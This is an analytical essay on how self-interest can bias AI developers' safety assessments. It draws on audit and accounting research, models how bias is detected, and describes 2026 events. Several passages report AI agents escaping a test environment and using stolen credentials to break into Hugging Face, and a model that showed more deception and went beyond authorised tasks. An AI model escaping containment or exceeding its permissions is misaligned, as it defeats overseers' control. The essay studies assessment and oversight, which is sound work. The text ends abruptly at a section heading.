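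Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, tested how auditors use a vague phrase. The correct treatment of an item depended on whether its amount could be "reasonably estimated". Some auditors worked under a rule that required the cautious treatment if it could, while others worked under a rule that justified the aggressive treatment in the same case. An auditor with a fixed idea of what the phrase meant would have been cautious under one rule and aggressive under the other.

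The auditors tended to interpret the vague phrase in whichever way was safer for them. They allowed the aggressive treatment when the client posed a moderate risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputation, but demanded the cautious treatment when that risk was high. In both cases, they interpreted the rule to fit.

The amount of room for bias matters outside accounting too. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) describes four experiments on people who had private, uncertain information and a motive to slant it. What they reported depended on how uncertain and vague the information was, as well as on what they stood to gain. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) examines factors that people want to take into account but know they shouldn't. For example, nobody on a safety team would cite a launch date as evidence that a model is safe, but the date could still influence which of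 two readings of an unclear test they choose.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer's policy forbids releasing any model with more than a 5% chance of a serious failure on a long unsupervised task. The safety team runs a new model on 1,000 such tasks. In 10 runs, the model deliberately disables a safeguard. In another 190, it does something less clear-cut, such as using a password it came across or deleting files it should have kept.

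The chance of a serious failure is 1% if only the 10 clear cases count as serious, and 20% if all 200 do. The policy doesn't define "serious", so a competent person could defend any figure in that range, and the team can report in good conscience that the model is below the limit.

Now suppose an outside body had prescribed the test and a counting rule in advance. Under the rule, a run counts as a serious failure if the model exceeds its permissions and doesn't report it, whatever its reason. The team finds that 60 runs clearly fit this description and 40 more are debatable because the model's report was incomplete. The defensible range is now 6% to 10%. Even if the team excludes all 40 debatable runs, the figure stays above 5%.

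The general rule is that the shift in a conclusion is the smaller of the pull of interest and the width of the defensible range. The pull is how far an assessor would move from an honest estimate if nobody ever asked for reasons. Strictly, the assessor can use only the part of the range that lies on the wanted side of the honest estimate:

shift = min(pull, honest estimate − lowest defensible estimate)

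If the honest estimate is 8%, an assessor who wants a low number could report as little as 1% under the loose policy, but no less than 6% under the prescribed test.

| Pull of interest | Reported chance, loose policy | Reported chance, prescribed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 7% |
| 4 points | 4% | 6% |
| 10 points | 1% | 6% |

A standard's strictness matters only when an assessor's bias is strong. It then determines how far the assessor's number moves and, in this case, whether the company may release the model. Outsiders can't observe the bias, which may differ between assessors, but a standard-setter can leave less room for it without knowing how strong it is.

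The formula simplifies Kunda's account, and nobody has measured its terms in a real safety assessment. The example also ignores chance variation between samples of tasks. More importantly, a narrow range of reported results can exclude the true failure rate. If the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, its true failure rate might be 15%, but every honest assessor would report 6% to 10%. Prescribing a test limits what the assessor can do with the results, but it doesn't ensure that the test is a good one.

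### When precise rules backfire

People can also learn from precise rules exactly what they have to get around. For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients who had tried to manipulate their reported profits. The auditors recalled 515 attempts. In some, the client had "structured" a transaction by changing the timing or terms of a deal to get the accounting result it wanted.

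| | Client had not structured the transaction | Client had structured the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 39% (115 of 292) | 33% (7 of 21) |
| Precise standard | 62% (97 of 156) | 15% (7 of 46) |

Auditors with a precise rule stopped many more of the ordinary attempts. But they seldom objected when a client had arranged its affairs to fit the rule, because the client could show that it had complied. Clients did this in 23% of attempts under precise standards and 7% under vague ones. Even so, attempts were corrected more often overall under precise standards (51%) than under vague ones (39%). These figures come from auditors' recollections of attempts they noticed, so the true figures could be quite different.

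Finance officers, who prepare the accounts that auditors check, sometimes behave better under vague rules. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, found that chief financial officers reported less aggressively under a less precise standard and agreed with each other more. An experiment by Peytcheva found a similar effect. Participants had to classify a picture as a duck or a rabbit, and had a financial reason to choose the rabbit. When the picture was ambiguous, fewer chose the rabbit under broad guidelines than under precise ones.

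These findings are the best evidence against premise 3, but a later experiment complicates them. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues asked 135 senior finance staff in the United States and Bangladesh whether a company should record a lease as a debt, which would make it miss the profit analysts expected. The precise rule counted a lease as a debt if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, while the vague rule required it to run for the "major part" of that life. Some participants learned that the company's managers could sell their shares at any time, and others that the managers had to hold them for at least five years.

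Participants with the vague rule were more cautious than those with the precise rule when managers could sell at once, as in the earlier study, but less cautious when managers had to wait. The managers' incentives made a clear difference only under the vague rule, where the average answer fell from 6.9 to 5.1 on a ten-point scale, with 10 meaning definitely recording the debt. Under the precise rule, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

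So interests swayed judgment more under the looser standard, as premise 3 says, although looseness did not always lead to more flattering accounts. Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors showed the same pattern when they used one phrase to justify both leniency and caution. Premise 3 is therefore better supported as a claim about how much interests influence judgment than about the direction of that influence.

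A precise standard can still leave a wide range of defensible judgments. In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, the lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth, so participants given the exact 75% rule still had to judge whether the eighth year counted. Nelson describes a similar problem among tax preparers. When Cuccia and colleagues gave preparers a stricter standard, the preparers interpreted the evidence more generously and made decisions just as aggressive as before.

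Some researchers doubt that stricter standards can solve the problem. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that even a little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgments. If so, a standard would have to specify nearly every step, from choosing the test to counting the results, to do much good. *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) gives another reason for caution, finding that the quality of accounts improved after American companies moved to a less rule-bound standard for recording sales, though a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

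Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes a theoretical model by Gao, Sapra and Xue in which rules work better than broad principles when the evidence is weak, because managers could otherwise manipulate the judgment, while principles work better when the evidence is good. Evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe is mostly weak, so rules would work better there, if the model applies outside accounting at all.

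Developers could work around a safety rule just as companies work around accounting rules. The counting rule in the invented example ignores any run in which the model reports its own misconduct, so a developer could train the model to report everything it did wrong. The measured failure rate might then drop below 5% even though the model broke its limits as often as before. More honest reports would be an improvement, but not the one the 5% limit was meant to secure.

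For accounting, Nelson proposes avoiding precise safe harbours and enforcing the standards vigorously. Vague wording then puts the company at risk because a regulator may reject its interpretation. Agoglia and colleagues found signs that finance officers were thinking about this risk, but Hunter and colleagues did not. The approach depends on someone outside the company who can reject a bad interpretation. An AI developer that interprets its own vague policy and also judges its own compliance faces much less risk of being overruled.

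### From auditors to AI staff

These experiments on students, auditors and finance officers don't measure the bias of people who work at AI companies, so the 8-point gap between the two groups of auditors doesn't show how many points to add to a developer's risk estimate. AI safety staff might be less biased than auditors because they chose a job that consists of looking for faults. But they might be more biased, because many own shares in their employer, which could matter to them far more than an imaginary client mattered to the auditors, and because their standards are looser than most accounting rules.

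Nobody appears to have published a direct test, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could take the evidence on an older model, remove anything that identified it, and give the file to safety staff at several developers. They would tell a random half of the staff that their own company had built the model, and the other half that a rival had. If both groups gave the same ratings, premise 3 would be much weaker for AI. If the ratings differed, researchers could repeat the test with a prescribed counting rule and see whether the gap narrowed. Developers would have to let their staff take part, even though the results might be unwelcome to them.

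The closest we have to direct evidence is disagreement over real thresholds. Cotra concluded from public material that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for faster AI research before the company said so. This suggests the threshold's wording left room for informed people to disagree. It doesn't show that self-interest swayed either side, because Anthropic had seen evidence that Cotra had not.

### Worried staff and proud companies

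Many people join safety teams because AI frightens them, and they may lean towards alarm. The formula leaves room for this bias too. In the invented example, an assessor whose honest estimate is 8% could report a figure up to 12 points higher but only 7 points lower, so a frightened assessor could go further wrong than a complacent one. An exaggerated warning could keep a useful model off the market, and after several of them executives could start to ignore the next.

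King (2002), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, found that self-serving bias disappeared when the participants playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to conform to the group's goals. A safety team that took pride in caution could reduce its members' bias in a similar way. But the same pressure could increase bias in a team whose shared goal was to release the model on time.

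Staff may also adjust to what their superiors want. In an experiment by Wilks that Nelson describes, audit managers judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. They were more likely to agree with a partner's preliminary view, particularly if they learned of it before they saw the evidence. A safety researcher who knows what the chief executive hopes to announce next month is in a similar position. Even if worried staff resist that influence and put the risk at between 1% and 20%, the executive who makes the decision can still settle on 4%.

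Another objection is that companies benefit when their models sound powerful, and calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A cynic might call the announcement good publicity. "Cannot rule out" is also a weak standard, since a company can truthfully say it of any ability it hasn't tested thoroughly.

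Customers want a product that is both powerful and safe, so a company might overstate both what its model can do and how well its safeguards work. The first would make the model's risk look higher, and the second would make it look lower. Outsiders can check many claims about ability by testing the released model, but they have a harder time checking whether safeguards are adequate, which leaves more room for bias in that part of the assessment. Someone who looked only for understated abilities could miss overstated safeguards.

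Rival developers can also reach different verdicts on their own safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Their models and safeguards differed, so both verdicts may have been right. But both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, so the contrast makes it harder to argue that financial interest dictates a single answer.

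### The model OpenAI shelved

Developers do sometimes withhold their own models on safety grounds. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

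OpenAI had already slowed some training that summer, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes how the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks to tighten its security and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

Kunda's theory allows for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, since people accept unwelcome conclusions when they can't find a respectable argument against them. But because the theory fits both a release and a cancellation, testing it requires a more specific prediction. Premise 3 predicts that companies will decide close calls in their own favor more often than a disinterested judge would. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests that Astra was fairly close to the threshold, so its cancellation is some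 evidence against motivated reasoning at OpenAI, at least in that decision.

The decision may not have gone against OpenAI's interests. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another model that deceived people or exceeded its authority could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. The auditors in Hackenbrack and Nelson's study became stricter when their own risk rose, and OpenAI's leaders may have done the same.

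One cancellation can't show how OpenAI usually decides, because the public hears about cancelled launches but can't tell when a team has talked itself into accepting a doubtful result and gone ahead with a release.

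## How biased assessments are detected

People detect bias in a judgment by comparing it with a later outcome, a standard, or an independent second judgment (Premise 4). To tell whether OpenAI's cancelled launch was typical, for example, someone would need a record of the company's close calls and a second opinion on each.

A single assessment isn't enough to detect bias. If a developer puts the chance of a serious failure at 2%, that could be an honest estimate of a 2% risk, a motivated estimate of an 8% risk, or an honest but unlucky estimate of an 8% risk. The published sentence is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it closely. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too low looks accurate until someone puts a known weight on it.

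If an assessor ignored a written rule, a critic can point to the rule. If outcomes over many cases are worse than an assessor predicted, the predictions were too optimistic, whatever the reason. A second opinion proves less than either of these, because it shows a disagreement without showing who is wrong.

A long series of assessments can sometimes look suspicious even with nothing to compare it to. If a policy forbids releasing a model with more than a 5% risk, and ten models in a row are rated between 4% and 5%, the real risks probably didn't cluster so neatly. But outsiders can't find such a pattern if the developer publishes words such as "low" instead of numbers.

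### A simple model of detection

Estimates of small risks often differ by multiples, so it helps to measure the gap between them in doublings. For example, 2% is two doublings below 8%. Let *b* be a developer's bias, the average number of doublings by which its estimates fall below those of a neutral reviewer with the same evidence. Honest people also disagree, so the gap varies from case to case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of that gap, and *n* the number of independent cases in which someone can compare the two estimates.

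A critic averages the *n* gaps and alleges bias only if the average is so large that an unbiased developer would produce it 5% of the time or less. The average has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, and a normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. The critic therefore needs an average gap above 1.645 × *s*/√*n*. For a developer with bias *b*, this happens with probability

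chance of detection = Φ(*b*√*n*/*s* − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The table uses a bias of half a doubling, which turns an honest 8% into about 5.7%.

| Comparisons (*n*) | Disagreement (*s*) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13% |
| 25 | 1 | 80% |
| 25 | 4 | 15% |
| about 400 | 4 | 80% |

With one comparison, the critic has a 13% chance of detecting the bias, not much better than the 5% chance of accusing an honest developer. Twenty-five comparisons are enough if honest assessors typically differ by a factor of two (*s* = 1). But a reviewer who sees only a summary has to guess at much of what the developer knew, and might easily differ from an honest developer by a factor of 16 (*s* = 4). With 25 comparisons, the reviewer would then catch the bias only 15% of the time, because quadrupling the noise multiplies the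 number of comparisons needed by sixteen.

A larger bias is easier to detect. Dev, the assessor in the earlier example who wrote 2% instead of 8%, has a bias of two doublings. A neutral reviewer with full access would detect this in a single comparison 64% of the time, while a reviewer with only a summary would detect it 13% of the time.

The model assumes that the reviewer is neutral. If the reviewer shares part of the developer's bias, the critic can observe only the difference between them. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.5 and the reviewer's is 0.4, perhaps because the reviewer hopes to be invited back. With *s* = 1, even 25 comparisons would reveal the bias only 13% of the time. If an alarmist reviewer's estimates are instead half a doubling too high, the same number of comparisons would lead the critic to wrongly accuse an honest developer 80% of the time.

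Nobody has measured *b* or *s* for real safety assessments, so these percentages are illustrative. The model also leaves out the developer's power to choose which cases the reviewer sees. It still shows why more access and more reviews can substitute for each other only up to a point. At one risk report every three to six months, a developer would take six to twelve years to produce 25.

### What agreement among colleagues is worth

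A developer may reply that many of its own staff read each assessment and agreed with it. How much this adds depends on how similar their errors are. If the errors of any two colleagues have a correlation of ρ, then *n* colleagues carry as much information as this number of independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, 10 colleagues count as 2.7 independent people and 100 colleagues count as about 3.3. A thousand also count as about 3.3, because the total cannot exceed 1/ρ. Going from 10 colleagues to 100 therefore adds roughly half an independent person, while adding one qualified outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a whole one.

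Colleagues are likely to make correlated errors because they read the same draft, rely on the same test results and often learned their methods from one another. The figure of 0.3 is only an example, but even at ρ = 0.1, a hundred colleagues count as about nine independent ones.

The formula covers only errors that differ from person to person. A bias that everyone shares doesn't average out. If 100 colleagues each give an estimate 30% too low, their average is also 30% too low, and their close agreement makes the wrong figure look precise.

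The same calculation applies to the separate judgments in a risk report. A reviewer could compare their own judgments with Anthropic's on all eight main claims in the misalignment section of its August report. If the differences between their judgments had a correlation of 0.3 across claims, the report would supply about 2.6 independent comparisons. A critic could then collect 25 from ten reports over two and a half to five years.

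### How a novice can choose between experts

Legislators, investors and journalists can't run these comparisons themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how novices like them can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman calls a claim esoteric if novices can't judge whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Novices need exoteric evidence about which expert is more likely to be right on an esoteric question, and Goldman identifies five sources of it.

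A novice listening to experts argue may notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject, even without knowing whether their premises are true. Goldman admits that the first expert may simply be the better debater. For frontier AI there is often no proper debate to listen to, because critics have only a summary to criticize and the developer can reply that its unpublished records answer their objection, a claim listeners can't check.

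The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warns against this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement is not evidence, because they would have agreed even if the guru was wrong. An additional opinion counts only when the person was more likely to reach it if it was true than if it was false. Safety researchers at a developer are not blind followers, but those who strongly disagree with the company may leave, which raises agreement among the remaining staff without making them more reliable.

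Other experts may vouch for one side, directly or through credentials such as degrees and licences. A doctorate in machine learning is decent evidence that someone understands the tests, but poor evidence that they have seen the relevant records. No licence exists for assessing frontier models. An evaluator's good reputation among researchers at rival companies is some evidence that its work is sound, because those researchers have the skill to judge the work and little reason to flatter the evaluator.

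Evidence about interests remains the most usable, because Goldman's novice needs no technical knowledge to see that an assessor owns shares in the company or depends on it for access. The novice could then prefer the expert with less at stake. But most people who know a frontier model well have a stake in its developer or a rival, so a novice who ignored everyone with an interest would have few people left to listen to. An interest is a reason to give an opinion less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

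Goldman is most hopeful about track records. A novice can't check an astronomer's reasoning about an eclipse predicted for next year, but can see whether it happens. An expert who gets many such predictions right has earned some trust on questions that novices still can't check.

Developers have no track record of predicting catastrophes, but they do make predictions about less serious matters. In Anthropic's February 2026 survey about Claude Opus 4.6, staff predicted what the model would be unable to do within three months, so by May someone with access to the company's work could have scored their answers. If developers regularly published dated forecasts of things outsiders could later verify, such as a model's score on a public test or the number of security incidents in the next quarter, novices could gather the track-record evidence Goldman wanted. A good record on those forecasts would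 still be weaker evidence of how well developers predict catastrophes, which may have different causes.

### Rechecking pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested the effect of supplying a missing comparison. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an environmental auditor each year. The auditor measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing.

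Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half the factories, chosen by lot, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so an auditor couldn't win business by being lenient.
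- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random fifth of the measuring points and took the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, but the engineers found from their readings that 59% did. The auditors' figures bunched just below the legal limit, the suspicious pattern that can appear in a series of ratings.

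Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same period and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

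Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show which helped most. It is also better evidence about dishonesty than about motivated reasoning. The market price of an audit was often too low to cover proper measurements, so some auditors had probably invented their readings. A recheck can deter an auditor who knows that a reading is false, but an assessor who sincerely believes a rating has less reason to change it.

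Gujarat also had advantages that AI regulators lack. The law set a numerical limit, and any competent engineer could measure the same chimney. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for outsiders to rerun a random fifth of a developer's safety tests on the same model. This could catch false or careless results, and tests the developer repeated until it got the answer it wanted. It would not show whether the results justified rating the risk as "low".

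### The frauds that Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

The engineers in Gujarat could count false reports because they had measured the chimneys' emissions. Counting undetected fraud in company accounts is harder. Dyck, Morse and Zingales addressed this problem in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) by using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

After Enron's bankruptcy, journalists, investors and regulators scrutinized Andersen's other clients. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, so those clients also had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to search the old books and blame any problems on their predecessor. Companies that had used other auditors received less scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse were exposed in each group.

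An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. Suppose frauds emerge at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other large companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the difference must come from the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients. At least 9% of the other companies must then have been committing fraud too, so ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of them. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some cases.

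With the real data, Dyck and colleagues also arrived at about one third. They estimated that around 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The calculation depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had been 1.5 times as likely to commit fraud, the estimated share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny catches would rise from a third to a half. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) provides some support for the assumption, finding that Andersen's large clients had not corrected their published accounts noticeably more often than the clients of other big audit firms.

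These companies had audited accounts, detailed rules and a regulator with legal powers, and most frauds still went undetected for a time. That weakens the contrast between AI and accounting. It also means that the absence of proven cases is weak evidence that AI safety assessments are unbiased. If five developers each published a biased assessment and critics had an independent 15% chance of exposing each one, there would be a 44% chance that they exposed none.

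Dyck and colleagues could make their estimate because some companies suddenly came under closer scrutiny for reasons mostly unrelated to their own conduct. A regulator could deliberately create the same conditions by randomly selecting safety assessments for full re-examination. The resulting estimate would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, but none of them could know in advance which assessment would be chosen.

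### When the prospect of scrutiny improves judgment

Expecting a check may also change how people think. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the evidence and found that telling people they will have to justify their judgments can reduce bias, increase it, or have no effect, depending on the circumstances.

It matters when people learn that they will have to explain a judgment. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read evidence about a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Participants who expected no questions gave too much weight to whatever they read first, while those told before reading that they would have to explain their verdict did not. Those told only after reading were as biased as those who expected no questions, because their first impression had already shaped how they understood the rest.

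How people reason also depends on their audience. When they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards that view, which saves them the trouble of thinking. When they have already taken a position, they look for arguments to defend it. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge how people reached their answer instead of whether it turned out well.

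People can think thoroughly and still judge badly. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours the student spent studying, and also gave them irrelevant facts about the student. People who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to all the information, including the irrelevant facts, and so made worse use of the study hours.

A safety team at a developer usually answers to executives whose wishes it can guess. If an outside reviewer arrives after the report is complete, the review may mainly lead the team to defend the report better. The research suggests telling the team about the review before it runs its tests, but revealing the reviewer's questions late. A reviewer known for alarm or leniency would also be less useful than one whose reaction the team can't predict, and a reviewer who sees only a summary is not well informed. These are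 inferences from laboratory studies, many of them with students, but the Gujarat auditors also knew about the rechecks before they took their readings.

### Data that outsiders can recompute

A developer can invite comparison by publishing data, without giving outsiders internal access. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released its record of how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

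Two days later METR published its own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which used OpenAI's figures for 13 models dating back to GPT-3.5. Each figure is the logarithm of a model's perplexity, the measure of prediction error described earlier, on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the figures. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

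A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), soon challenged METR's reading in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that the bend mostly fits what was already public. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem in about March 2026 with a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could quickly use its idle computing power. gw did not claim to be certain of this, but called it the explanation to beat and said METR should have included it.

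Both sides in this exchange had the same 13 numbers, so nobody had to trust anyone else's arithmetic. They disagreed about the cause, and their explanations lead to different predictions. If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, progress should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI tools are making its researchers much faster, progress could continue at this pace or speed up. Anyone can check this in 2027 if OpenAI keeps publishing.

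Figures from a second company would also help, because a failure specific to OpenAI would not bend a rival's curve, while a general acceleration should bend both at around the same time. The dates of the bends can be compared even though scores on different test texts can't. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and Kaplan remarked there that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

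Outsiders could recompute METR's slopes, but they could not repeat OpenAI's measurements because they have neither the older models' weights nor the code used as the test. OpenAI also published its figures voluntarily and could stop if a future one embarrassed it.

Bias is much harder to detect when a graph is published without its underlying data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR graph of the capabilities of Anthropic's models in several ways, including without the trend lines and with only the public models. A sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also seemed to fit quite well. But dprkay noted that METR had been free to share almost none of the relevant data, so readers could redraw the graph but not find out how its points had been determined.

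### Incidents

Accidents and near misses are the closest thing AI has to outcomes for checking safety assessments, and they happen much more often than catastrophes. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

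An incident can be much more informative than a quiet year. Suppose one team put the chance of such a break-in at 1% a year and another put it at 20%. A year without a break-in favours the first team by only 1.24 to 1, but one break-in favours the second team by 20 to 1. Safety teams make many such assumptions about whether test environments stay secure and whether monitors raise the alarm in time, and an incident may test several at once.

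A single incident doesn't prove that an assessment was biased. A team that estimated a 1% risk may have been unlucky or mistaken. To show that the team tended to underestimate risk, a critic would need its earlier predictions in writing and would have to find that they were too low more often than chance would explain. Few developers publish predictions precise enough to score.

The public also sees only some of the incidents. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim was outside OpenAI and had its own servers to examine. When agents broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July, nobody outside the company could have noticed, and outsiders can discuss the breach because OpenAI published a short report on it. As with corporate fraud, a company with more known incidents may have worse models, or it may only be looking harder and disclosing more. Judging developers by a simple count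 could therefore penalize the more honest one.

### Staff who speak out

Employees can see problems that published data and incidents don't reveal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure, or losing responsibilities.

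Staff at AI companies have spoken out through public warnings and petitions. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new rules in September after an Anthropic researcher went public with fears that the technology would escape human control. According to a letter from three former OpenAI employees, 394 of the company's staff signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. These show the public that insiders are worried, but to expose a biased assessment, someone has to disclose what the assessor saw and left out, which is usually confidential.

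Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote the letter, worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them in autumn 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

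OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to ABC News, OpenAI also denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publish details of what each person had done.

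Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the matter within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

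Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about a security concern with OpenAI's Astra model. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

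Outsiders can't tell who is right, for the same reasons they can't judge a safety assessment. OpenAI calls its policies clear, and the researchers say the lines were shifting. The written rules and the messages to METR would do much to settle this, but neither is public, and no independent person has published a finding. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since employers often avoid publishing allegations against former staff. It also has to be able to punish real breaches of confidentiality. A developer that couldn't would probably share less with its own safety researchers and with outside evaluators.

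The dismissals could discourage others even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because the remaining staff have to guess where the limits are. Suppose ten employees know about a serious flaw in an assessment, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling someone outside the company. The chance that at least one of them does is 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, that falls to 40%. Korbak and colleagues say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but one would also expect the dismissals to cause such fear.

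Something similar had happened at OpenAI before. In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said a memo he had sent to the board about weak security had contributed to his firing. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

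One fear in the 2026 letter was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company instead signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

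Money and legal protection can make it easier for employees to come forward. Under a federal law, Americans who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. California's SB 53 offers no reward, but it bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a serious danger. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but the law does not list outside evaluators such as METR.

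## What outside reviewers found in one developer's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety assessments since 2025, usually with records that the public could not see, so its reviews are the closest thing to a test of the argument. If the argument is right, METR should have found problems that nobody could have found from the published documents alone, and most of those problems should have made the models look safer than the evidence justified.

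A problem in a risk report may be an error, which the company's own records contradict, or a choice that a competent assessor could defend. Bias can produce either kind, but only a pattern of problems can show bias.

### The pilot and the sabotage report

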